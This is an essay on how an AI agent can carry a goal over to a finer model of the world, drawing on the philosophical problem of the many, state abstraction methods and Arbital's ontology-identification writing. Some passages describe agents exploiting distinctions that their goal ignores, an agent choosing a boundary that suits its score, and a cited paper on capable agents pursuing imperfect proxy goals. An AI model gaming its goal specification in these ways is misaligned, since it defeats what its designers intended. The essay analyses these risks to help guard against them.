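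A category's realizers can also support the same predictions but differ in value. Imagine a machine that is as likely as the animals to avoid places where it was damaged. On Putnam's account, the machine is in pain if the rest of its functional organisation is also right. Others hold that what all pains share is that they hurt, and Kim notes that they would reject any reduction of pain. Block doubts that pain has a functional definition, and he sets consciousness aside when he argues that different realizers can follow the same laws, so those laws don't settle whether the machine suffers. If the agent's designers wanted to prevent pain because injured creatures avoid useful places, the machine's state is as bad as an animal's. But if they wanted to prevent suffering, the agent still has to find out whether the machine's state hurts.

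## Which particles belong to a valued object?

An agent that has sorted substances into kinds still has to decide where each object ends. Suppose it has decided that jadeite counts as jade and wants to keep a certain jadeite bead. Its fine model gives the position of every atom, including some that are working loose from the bead's surface, but its old model contained only the bead. To apply its goal, the agent has to decide which atoms make up the bead, and many answers are equally good.

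### The problem of the many

Peter Unger introduced this puzzle in 1980 as the "problem of the many", using clouds as the main example. A small cloud is a swarm of water droplets that thins out gradually, although its edge looks sharp from the ground. Suppose 20 droplets are neither clearly in the cloud nor clearly outside it. Including or leaving out each one gives 2²⁰, or about a million, collections of droplets. Each looks like a cloud and is about as good a candidate for the cloud as any other. If all of them are clouds, there are about a million clouds where we saw one, and if none is, there is no cloud.

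Picking a collection of middling size would not help, because 184,756 collections contain exactly ten of the 20 droplets. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger stresses that many of the collections are the same size. Swapping a droplet on the left edge for one on the right gives a different collection with the same number of droplets, and perhaps the same mass and volume. The puzzle therefore differs from the paradox of the heap, in which someone removes grains of sand one at a time until no heap is left.

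Peter Geach's version, which the blog post *Geach on the Cat on the Mat Problem* (2006) quotes at length, concerns a cat called Tibbles, alone on a mat. Tibbles has at least 1,000 hairs. Let c be the whole cat and, for each n from 1 to 1,000, let cₙ be everything except the nth hair. If we plucked out the first hair, c₁ would clearly be a cat. But plucking out a hair cannot create a cat, so c₁ must have been one already. The same reasoning applies to every hair, so there are at least 1,001 cats on the mat.

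Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, first published in 1993, replies that the plucking creates nothing and only turns c₁ from a part of Tibbles into the whole of Tibbles. Lewis then restores the puzzle by supposing that Tibbles is shedding. The 1,000 hairs are so loose that each is only questionably part of the cat, and all 1,001 candidates have an equal claim to be the cat. So does any collection that leaves out some other combination of loose hairs, which brings the total to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

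Each candidate assigns every particle either to Tibbles or to the surroundings. This gives a coarse-graining map, because we can then work out from a fine state where Tibbles is and how much the cat weighs. The maps agree on almost everything anyone would ask, such as whether the cat is on the mat or asleep. If Tibbles weighs 4 kilograms and the loose hairs weigh 0.1 grams together, the candidates' weights differ by at most 0.0025 percent. The maps disagree about whether the cat includes hair 17, but an agent that knows exactly how loose that hair is has nothing more to find out. Lewis admits that his appeal to natural properties doesn't help here, because the differences in nature are too gradual to single out one candidate.

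### No cats, many cats or one

Unger argued in 1980 that there are no clouds, cats or people. This avoids an arbitrary choice but is very hard to accept, and Unger is now embarrassed by such arguments and treats his own existence as undeniable. His 1980 answer would be useless to an agent with a goal about cats, because every fine state would map to "no cat" and the agent would have no reason to feed Tibbles.

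Geach accepts that all the candidates are cats but denies that they are different cats. On this view, c and c₁ are different lumps of tissue but the same cat. *The Problem of the Many*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual objection that if they are the same cat, they should have the same properties, yet only one includes the first hair.

Lewis offers a version that doesn't need Geach's theory of identity. Two things can share all their parts, none of them, or anything in between, and the candidates for Tibbles share nearly everything. Strictly speaking there are many cats, but they are almost identical, and in ordinary life we count almost identical things as one. We count roads in a similar way. If two roads merge for a short stretch, someone who crosses there crosses only one road.

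But, as Lewis points out, some candidates overlap too little to be almost identical. Fred's house could include the attached garage or not, yet Fred has only one house. Dan López de Sa suggests that we normally count only things that don't overlap at all, which gives the right answer for the house. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that someone can have three ways to get to the office even if all three start down the same driveway.

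Other philosophers hold that exactly one candidate is a cat. Epistemicists think that some fact, probably about how people use the word "cat", determines which one, but that nobody can know the answer. Ned Markosian holds that only one of the collections composes an object at all, and that nothing explains why. Both views correctly imply that there is one cat. But Lewis objects that no hidden fact could settle the matter, because speakers never decided how the answer would depend on such facts. An agent that accepted epistemicism also still wouldn't know which candidate is the cat, and could only spread its probability over the candidates.

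The fourth answer, supervaluation, uses a method that Bas van Fraassen developed for sentences whose terms lack a definite reference. People never decided exactly which particles "Tibbles" covers, so many boundaries are admissible, and each picks out exactly one cat. By the rule that Field applied to Newton's word "mass", "there is one cat on the mat" is true because it holds on every admissible boundary, while "the cat includes hair 17" is neither true nor false because it holds on only some of them.

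Supervaluation has the odd consequence that it is true that something on the mat is a cat, though no candidate is definitely a cat. Lewis compares this to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse. Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, lists several more objections, including Neil McKinnon's, that nobody can give a plausible account of which boundaries are admissible. McKinnon's objection matters most to an agent, which would need such an account to check whether all the admissible maps agree. Lewis grants that the range of admissible boundaries is itself somewhat indeterminate, but the agent doesn't need its exact limits when every boundary near them gives the same answer, as with the number of cats on the mat.

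Lewis keeps both of his answers. Supervaluation suits everyday talk and handles the case of Fred's garage. Counting by near-identity still gives a sense in which there is one cat, even if someone insists that all the candidates are cats.

Tibbles can survive the loss of a hair but a mere lump of matter cannot, which suggests that Tibbles is something the collections make up rather than one of the collections. Openshaw, in *Thinking about Many*, shows that the puzzle returns on this view, because if one lump makes up a cat, a lump that differs from it by a single particle should make one up too. Squires (2024), in *A Hylomorphic Solution to the Problem of the Many*, draws on Thomas Aquinas and argues that a single "substantial form" makes the matter one cat and rules out any others. This would settle the number of cats, but an agent whose fine model lists only particles has no way to look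 for the form.

### Goals that count objects

Suppose an agent's old goal assigns a value of 1 to each cat. Each admissible map uses one boundary for Tibbles and counts one cat, worth 1, so the agent doesn't have to choose among the maps. It gets the same result if it accepts all the candidates as cats but counts near-copies as one.

The goal gives bad results if the agent counts every candidate as a separate cat. Tibbles would be worth 2¹⁰⁰⁰, while two other cats with ten loose hairs each would together be worth 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048. The agent would let both die to save Tibbles. It would also refuse to brush Tibbles, because removing one loose hair would halve the number of cats it counts on the mat. The mistake is to add up the values that different maps give to the same cat, when each map was supposed to be a complete translation of the old model.

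Some philosophers accept a similar multiplication for people. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes six people sharing a pie cut into six equal slices. A person's first slice gives 32 units of enjoyment and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the six is due for an operation that will divide them into 100 people. On one theory of personal identity, those 100 people already exist and share a single body until the operation. If each body gets one slice, 105 people enjoy 32 units each, or 3,360 in total. If the shared body gets the whole pie, 100 people enjoy 63 units each, or 6,300 in total. Maximizing total wellbeing therefore means giving the other five nothing.

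Unger thinks the number of minds matters more than the number of bodies. If someone eats a piece of chocolate, saying that one body is digesting it or that billions of overlapping bodies are is little more than a choice of words. But Unger finds it incredible that billions of separate subjects are tasting it. If minds are not physical, all those bodies could support a single mind. Hud Hudson, whose argument Squires reports, objects that assigning the mind to one of the bodies would be arbitrary, and that assigning it to all of them gives one person many bodies, which Unger is willing to accept.

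Candidates can also overlap in time. *The existence of personites* (Eklund 2019) discusses personites, Mark Johnston's term for person-like things that last for only part of a person's life, such as from age 20 to age 50. Johnston points out that if they all count, a benefit to someone with a long life can count for more than the same benefit to someone with a short one. For example, if we divide lives into whole years, the twentieth year of a 40-year life belongs to 420 unbroken stretches of years, and the twentieth year of an 80-year life belongs to 1,220.

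An obvious reply is that only the longest stretch is a person, just as part of a cloud is not another cloud. Johnston objects that whether something matters morally should not depend on what comes before or after it. This objection is serious for anything that can suffer, but it does not apply to clouds or beads, so an agent can count only the longest or largest version of each and ignore the parts.

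Some counting goals remain unstable even when near-copies are counted as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from W. V. O. Quine, in which a mountain with two peaks proves less connected on closer inspection than it looked. We could say there are one or two mountains, but not three. An agent that wants to climb as many mountains as possible would score 1 or 2 for the same pair of peaks, depending on the map.

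### Goals that measure an amount

A goal that depends on an amount, such as the mass of gold in a nugget, changes only by the particles at the border. Suppose one more gram never changes utility by more than L, and the questionable particles weigh m grams in total. For any two boundaries, with maps φ₁ and φ₂, and any fine state s,

|U(φ₁(s)) − U(φ₂(s))| ≤ L × m.

Suppose an agent wants as much gold as possible and can take one of two nuggets. Each has 0.01 grams of loose flakes that may or may not be part of it.

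| Weight without flakes: first nugget | Weight without flakes: second nugget | Which is heavier? |
|---|---|---|
| 10.000 g | 10.200 g | The second, wherever we draw the boundaries |
| 10.000 g | 10.005 g | Depends on which flakes we include |

In the second row, the agent can make only a small error, because the nuggets differ by at most 0.015 grams under any choice of boundaries. The choice matters more when the border is large. If Fred's house has 150 square metres of floor and the garage has 30, and the agent's goal is about floor area, whether the garage counts as part of the house changes that area by a fifth.

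The agent also has to count the material only once. Adding up the masses of all the candidates for Tibbles would give a total about as absurd as counting every candidate as a cat. With gold this is easy to avoid, because each atom has one mass no matter how many objects include it. Eklund considers the same approach for pleasure, adding up the pleasure itself regardless of how many overlapping creatures have it. But this works only if overlapping creatures share a single pleasure. If different creatures always have distinct pleasures, the agent has to count the creatures before it can measure the pleasure. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, finds none of the proposed fixes for such sums very promising and continues to count the most salient systems at each level of organisation.

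### Goals with a sharp threshold

Suppose an agent gets 1 for having a diamond of at least one carat and 0 otherwise. A carat is 0.2 grams, or about 10²² carbon atoms. The firmly attached atoms in a certain stone are three short of a carat, and ten more atoms cling loosely to its surface. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which loose atoms count as part of the stone. The stone reaches one carat in the 968 that include at least three of them and falls short in the other 56. So a difference of a few atoms can decide whether the agent gets 1 or 0, though it would hardly affect a goal about the diamond's mass.

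Jewellers have never had to decide exactly which atoms belong to a diamond, because a scale that reads to a thousandth of a carat cannot register a difference of much less than 10¹⁹ atoms. Their rule for what counts as a one-carat stone has therefore worked without specifying whether to include loose atoms. An agent can often avoid the problem too, by choosing a stone of 1.01 carats, which is heavy enough wherever the agent draws the boundary. But if its goal is to cut as many one-carat stones as possible from a larger diamond, it has a reason to make each stone only just heavy enough. Its plans would then keep producing stones whose value depends on whether a few loose atoms count.

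## How should an agent choose among maps that fit equally well?

An agent can often avoid choosing among maps by acting so that they all agree, as with the stone of 1.01 carats. Before relying on this, the agent should work out how much the choice of map could matter.

### How far apart can two maps be?

Suppose φ and ψ both pass every test the agent has. Let R be the range of U, its highest value minus its lowest. For any plan, the expected utilities under the two maps differ by at most

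R × P(φ(s) ≠ ψ(s)),

where s is the fine state that the plan leads to. The proof takes two lines:

1. The difference in expected utility is the average of U(φ(s)) − U(ψ(s)) over the states the plan might lead to.
2. That quantity is 0 wherever the maps agree and lies between −R and R everywhere else, so its average is at most R times the probability of disagreement, in either direction.

The bound also limits how much an agent can lose by picking the wrong map. Suppose the agent follows the best plan under φ when it should have used ψ. If the maps disagree with probability p under that plan and q under the best plan under ψ, the agent loses at most R(p + q).

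These probabilities may be small in ordinary life but become large once an agent starts to optimise. In the three-switch example, the old lamp's ON state could be "a is 1" (map φ) or "b is 1" (map ψ), and R is 1. Suppose the lamp's old button held both switches at 1, so the maps agreed whenever anyone was pressing it. Now the agent learns to hold each switch separately, and keeping a switch at 1 uses electricity worth 0.1 per step.

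| Plan | Probability that the maps disagree | Utility per step under φ | Utility per step under ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold both switches at 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hold a at 1 and b at 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Hold a at 0 and b at 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

An agent that trusts φ will turn b off, because b is worth nothing under φ and turning it off saves a little electricity. The maps then disagree at every step, and they differ by as much as the bound allows. The same thing can happen with any distinction that a map ignores, because an agent that trusts the map has reason to change the ignored feature for even a tiny gain.

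Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* about agents that maximise an imperfect stand-in for their designer's preferences. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and extreme competence is dangerous. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network would probably fall over, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes outcomes valuable as well as safe. Its conditions are harsher than those in the lamp example, because the stand-in may carry very little information about what the designer wants, whereas φ and ψ agree in half of the eight states.

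Under each map, holding both switches at 1 is only 0.1 worse than the best plan. An agent that gave the maps equal weight would choose it, because it averages 0.8 and the other plans average 0.4. If a weak fuse allowed only one switch to be at 1, averaging would not favor either switch.

### Carbon isotopes and chimpanzees

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses diamond as an example of a goal that seems easy to define. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an agent has to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent's designers know about atoms but not nuclei.

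The agent's designers could try to protect the goal of making diamond by letting the agent consider only models made of indivisible atoms. But then its simplest explanation of nuclear experiments would be that a huge computer, itself made of atoms, simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would try to make diamond in the universe outside this supposed computer. An agent that accepted nuclear physics but gave every universe with nuclear physics the same utility would behave the same way, because nothing it did in those universes could affect its score. So the agent needs some way to translate its goal into the terms of nuclear physics.

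The obvious translation is that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons. But such nuclei can have different numbers of neutrons, and the agent must decide whether the heavier isotopes count. Yudkowsky's example of a heavier isotope is carbon-14. (One version of the example calls carbon-14 the second most common isotope. That is carbon-13, which makes up about 1.1 percent of natural carbon, compared with about one atom in a trillion for carbon-14.)

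For diamond made from ordinary carbon, the choice of map makes little difference. Even if only carbon-12 counts, about 95 percent of the atoms still add to the total, because they and their four neighbours are all carbon-12. But if the agent has used up its carbon-12 and has a store of pure carbon-13, one map gives full value to any diamond it could make from that store, and the other gives none.

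Carbon-14, unlike carbon-13, is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An agent that wants diamond to last therefore has a reason to avoid carbon-14, whether or not it counts as carbon.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which is usually a question about how much we should care about chimpanzees. Someone who had met only typical humans and rocks would never need to ask it. Once we learn that minds depend on parts, such as brain regions and abilities, we can describe a creature that has only some of them. If we then redefine "person" in terms of those parts, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, even if we never considered them. Yudkowsky concludes that redefining a category that matters to our values is itself a value judgement.

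This is convincing for chimpanzees, because two people could agree on every fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. It doesn't follow that every part of a translation is a value judgement. Arbital separates out the more formal task of carrying the goal over to the clear cases (carbon-12, if there were no other isotopes) and detecting the border cases so that the agent can ask about them.

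### Grouping states by what decisions need

If the choice of map depends on values, the method that chooses the cells could take those values into account. Kinney and Watson do this by revising causal feature learning, which merges states that have the same effects. They illustrate the problem with invented figures about smoking and age at death.

| Intervention | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or over | Expected utility |
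|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Smoke another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| Don't smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

The original method keeps the two kinds of smoking apart because their probabilities differ slightly. It merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or over, because the two are equally likely in every row. Kinney and Watson's version merges two outcomes only if they are equally good whichever intervention leads to them. It merges two interventions if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. So it merges the two kinds of smoking and keeps early and late deaths apart.

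Kinney and Watson also applied both methods to the Pacific weather data that earlier researchers had used to recover El Niño. The original method found four wind patterns. When they supplied a strong preference for sea temperatures near 26°C, their version found only one distinct pattern, the westerly wind that brings El Niño.

The resulting cells depend on the agent's options as well as its values. The brands share a cell only because not smoking is better than both. If the agent had to smoke, Marlboro would be the best choice and the two brands would need separate cells. The rule also puts every inferior option in the same cell, so it would not distinguish a small mistake from a disaster.

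Computer scientists have similar methods for Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains with actions and rewards. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified ways to merge states that an agent doesn't need to tell apart. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises the five types.

| What merged states must share | Is the best plan in the merged model always best in the fine model? |
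|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of moving to each cell | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | No |

The last type can merge states that need separate cells even though they call for the same action. Suppose an agent at a junction can turn left into a room with a prize of 10 behind a door, or right into a room where the prize is 1. The best action in either room is to open the door, so this type allows us to merge the rooms. But then both turns lead to the same cell, and even a small reward for turning right would send the agent to the smaller prize. In a grid world with four state variables, Walsh and colleagues found that the third type kept three variables, the fourth kept two and the last kept one, and that only the last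 led to a bad plan.

Decision-centered methods keep somewhat more, namely the best action and the loss from each wrong one. But *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) warns that they still don't group states well. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies ways to merge states that are only nearly equivalent, for agents that can accept a small loss.

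### The missing input

All of these methods require utilities or rewards for fine states, or for the outcomes they lead to, but an agent in an ontological crisis has utilities only for coarse states. It could use the transferred utility U∘φ for the fine states, but then the method just confirms φ.

With the three switches, for example, if the agent uses φ, every state with a = 1 is worth 1 and every other state is worth 0. Kinney and Watson's rule for outcomes merges equally good states, so it returns the partition by a. If the agent uses ψ, the rule returns the partition by b. Each of the 127 ways to divide the eight states into two cells would pass this test, including those that predict the lamp badly.

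Kinney and Watson consider a similar complaint, that an algorithm given an agent's interests only repeats them and discovers nothing about the world. They reply that scientific discovery is itself directed at goals. This defends their method well for a doctor or a fisherman, who knows which outcomes are good and wants a simpler model of what causes them, but it doesn't help an agent that has lost track of which outcomes are good.

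Walsh and colleagues' algorithm solves several earlier decision problems, finds which variables mattered in any of them, and keeps those variables for a new problem. An agent could treat its past decisions about the lamp as the earlier problems. But the algorithm assumes that the old and new problems describe states with the same variables, and in an ontological crisis they do not.

A more general method is unlikely to remove the need for this input. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents an automated method that starts from a property the user wants to preserve, and its authors remark that no such method can be expected to work for every property and problem structure.

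Colthurst (2013) suggests giving the agent meta-preferences, which are preferences about utility functions themselves. The proposal came from a complaint about de Blanc's method. Suppose an agent's old model divides a line into ten places, its new one divides it into a hundred, and it wants to get as far along as possible. Even with the right map, the transferred utility rises in nine jumps, and the agent probably wants it to rise smoothly. A commenter replied that de Blanc's maps are stochastic and can smooth out the jumps. Colthurst would have the agent choose the utility function that its meta-preferences favour most, provided that the average over each of the ten old places equals that place's old utility. The meta-preferences might favour smooth, simple and symmetric functions.

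These are sensible preferences, but they don't separate the switches:

- **Smoothness:** transferred utility changes with probability 0.1 per step under either map.
- **Simplicity:** either map requires reading one switch.
- **Symmetry:** the system behaves the same if we flip b, or if we flip a and c together. The map that uses a is unaffected by the first change and reversed by the second, and the map that uses b is the other way round.

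Colthurst acknowledges that mathematics can only partly settle which map to choose, and that designers have to give a robot good meta-preferences as well as a good utility function.

### Comparing the remaining guides

The agent can still use several guides that do not require utilities for fine states. The table shows how they apply to the switches, jade, diamond and a new case. In the new case, the old goal was to keep a person alive, and a surgeon gradually replaces that person's neurons with electronic parts that send the same signals.

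| Guide | Is ON a or b? | Is jade one kind or two? | Do heavier isotopes count as carbon? | Is the person still alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive fit | Tie | Depends on the prediction | Yes for chemical bonds, no for radioactivity | Yes, judging by behaviour |
| Causal fit | Tie, unless an old control sets only one | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | Yes, for effects that depend only on the signals |
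| Causal strength | Tie | Two | Separate kinds | Separate kinds |
| Structure of the samples | Tie, if a and b always agreed | Only nephrite, if all the samples were nephrite | Carbon-13 yes, carbon-14 unclear | No, if neurons are essential |
| Functional role | The switch that worked the lamp | One, for carving | Yes, for jewellery | Yes |
| Reason for valuing it | Depends on what the light was for | One for beauty, two for rarity | Silent if diamond is valued for itself | Depends on whether experience continues |

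Predictive and causal fit are the best guides for rejecting maps. A map that gets the old model's predictions wrong is probably a bad translation, whatever its other merits. But fit does not distinguish a from b, and for kinds such as jade, which map fits best depends on the prediction or effect in question.

Causal strength, measured by effective information, splits the last three categories because any lasting difference raises the score. Jadeite beads stay jadeite and nephrite beads stay nephrite, so a model that distinguishes them carries one bit about the next state, while a model that treats them as one kind carries none. Someone who collects beads for their beauty has no reason to care about that bit. Causal strength seems the weakest of the six guides for translating a goal.

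Any diamond from which people learned the word "carbon" contained about 1 percent carbon-13, so a rule that excluded carbon-13 would classify part of every such sample as not carbon. Natural diamonds are far too old to contain any of their original carbon-14, so these samples don't settle whether the word covers that isotope.

Structure and functional role conflict most sharply over whether the patient is still alive. Suppose the living people in the old samples all had biological neurons. The operation then kills the patient if that structure is what counts, but the patient survives if being alive depends on what the parts do. Better predictions would not settle this, because both sides can expect the patient to wake up and talk.

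Knowing why someone values something can settle such conflicts. If a family wanted the patient alive so they could keep talking together, the operation preserves what they wanted. If they wanted the patient to go on having experiences, they need to know whether the electronic parts support experience, which behaviour alone may not show.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that when something we value turns out to consist of certain parts, we should by default value the parts as we valued the whole. A person who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The default is less clear if the person had also counted the "heat" of chilli peppers as warmth. They could go on valuing both, or decide on reflection that only the heat of a fireplace was worth wanting.

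Reasons are especially useful when the old goal rests on a false theory. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. Arbital suggests that, after learning caloric doesn't exist, they go back to the feelings about warmth that led them to value caloric, rather than look for the closest thing to it, perhaps electricity. This advice doesn't apply when a theory needs revising but no premise has turned out to be false. For example, someone who believes in private property and learns that bodies constantly exchange atoms with the air can keep the theory and adapt it to atoms.

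But this guide fails for the diamond maximiser, which wants diamond for its own sake and so has no further reason to consult. Reasons also contain coarse terms, such as "beauty" and "experience", which may need translating too. An agent can therefore use the reason behind a goal only if that reason is easier to translate than the goal.

### Is there a fact about what the old goal meant?

If the guides don't single out one map, the old goal may still have a definite meaning that the agent has not found. Alternatively, the goal may never have covered the new cases, so someone has to decide how it applies to them.

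Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that facts can settle which map is right. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. If two variables both meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for guaranteed translation, each is a function of the other, so a goal stated in terms of one can be translated into the other in only one way, apart from how the values are labeled.

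This is good evidence that minds agree about central cases, but much weaker evidence that they agree about border cases. A child who has seen a few diamond rings will probably recognise the next one, but neither the child nor the parents have learned anything about carbon-14. Wentworth and Lorell themselves start from Quine's point that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures.

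The agent's history may include facts that both models leave out. Suppose the agent's old lamp sensor was wired to switch a. Then switch a caused all the readings from which the agent learned about the lamp, so "ON" seems to have referred to switch a even before the agent knew there were switches. Arbital similarly discusses defining diamonds as the causes of pictures labelled as diamonds. But a reading has many causes, including the wire and the person who pressed the button, so the agent still has to know which cause the goal was about.

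The case for treating the choice as a decision is strongest when nothing in the old use could have depended on the difference. LaPorte took this view of heavy water, and carbon-14 in diamonds seems similar. Arbital adds that consistency doesn't force an answer. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth and one that values the motion of particles are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. Someone confused about which to be has to choose. Colthurst imagines a robot that is cautious about risking one resource and then discovers another, and says there is "no predetermined right or wrong answer" about how cautious it should be with the new one.

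Even when no fact settles which map is right and the agent must simply decide, it isn't necessarily free to pick the map that gives it the highest score, because some decisions fit its other values or its designers' wishes better than others. One research aim listed on Arbital is an agent with no motive to influence how it identifies its own goal. Such an agent would treat the boundaries of its categories as historical facts that its later actions can't change. This policy seems wise even where no such facts exist, since it removes the temptation to choose a convenient map.

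The agent should look for different information under each view. Under the first, it should look for records of how it learned the old goal, such as the wiring of its sensors or a lesson in which a and b differed. People can also provide new evidence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives conditions under which human feedback leaves no ambiguity about the human's values, and uses translations between the human's concepts and the AI's to help meet those conditions.

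On the second view, such records may not settle which map to use, and the agent needs to know what would happen under each map, what the people concerned would choose after seeing those outcomes, and who has the right to decide. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), on extending values to new situations, treats retraining on new data during deployment as essential. People who label that data may be deciding what the goal will cover as much as reporting what it covered before.

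Choosing between a and b takes only one bit. But Marklund and colleagues argue that specifying a safe goal for a highly capable agent would take an impractically large number of bits, so an agent with many ambiguous categories can't ask about all of them. It should ask first where the answer matters most. If the agent can hold both switches at 1, it gets 0.8 per step without asking and 0.9 if it knows the right switch, so the answer adds 0.1 per step. If the fuse allows only one switch, guessing gives an average of 0.4, so the answer adds 0.5.

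Arbital advises the agent to ask its programmers about such ambiguities instead of maximising an average over the maps, especially when the maps call for different strategies. For the lamp without the fuse, averaging is nearly as good as asking, but with the fuse it amounts to choosing at random.

To ask its programmers, the agent must first find them in the new model. If it thought of them as made of atoms and now finds only quantum fields, it must also translate "programmer". A commenter on the article replied that however the agent first learned what a programmer is, the same process should work again under the new physics. That is plausible for this purpose, because the agent only has to recognise ordinary people in ordinary situations, where reasonable maps for "programmer" will almost always pick out the same people.
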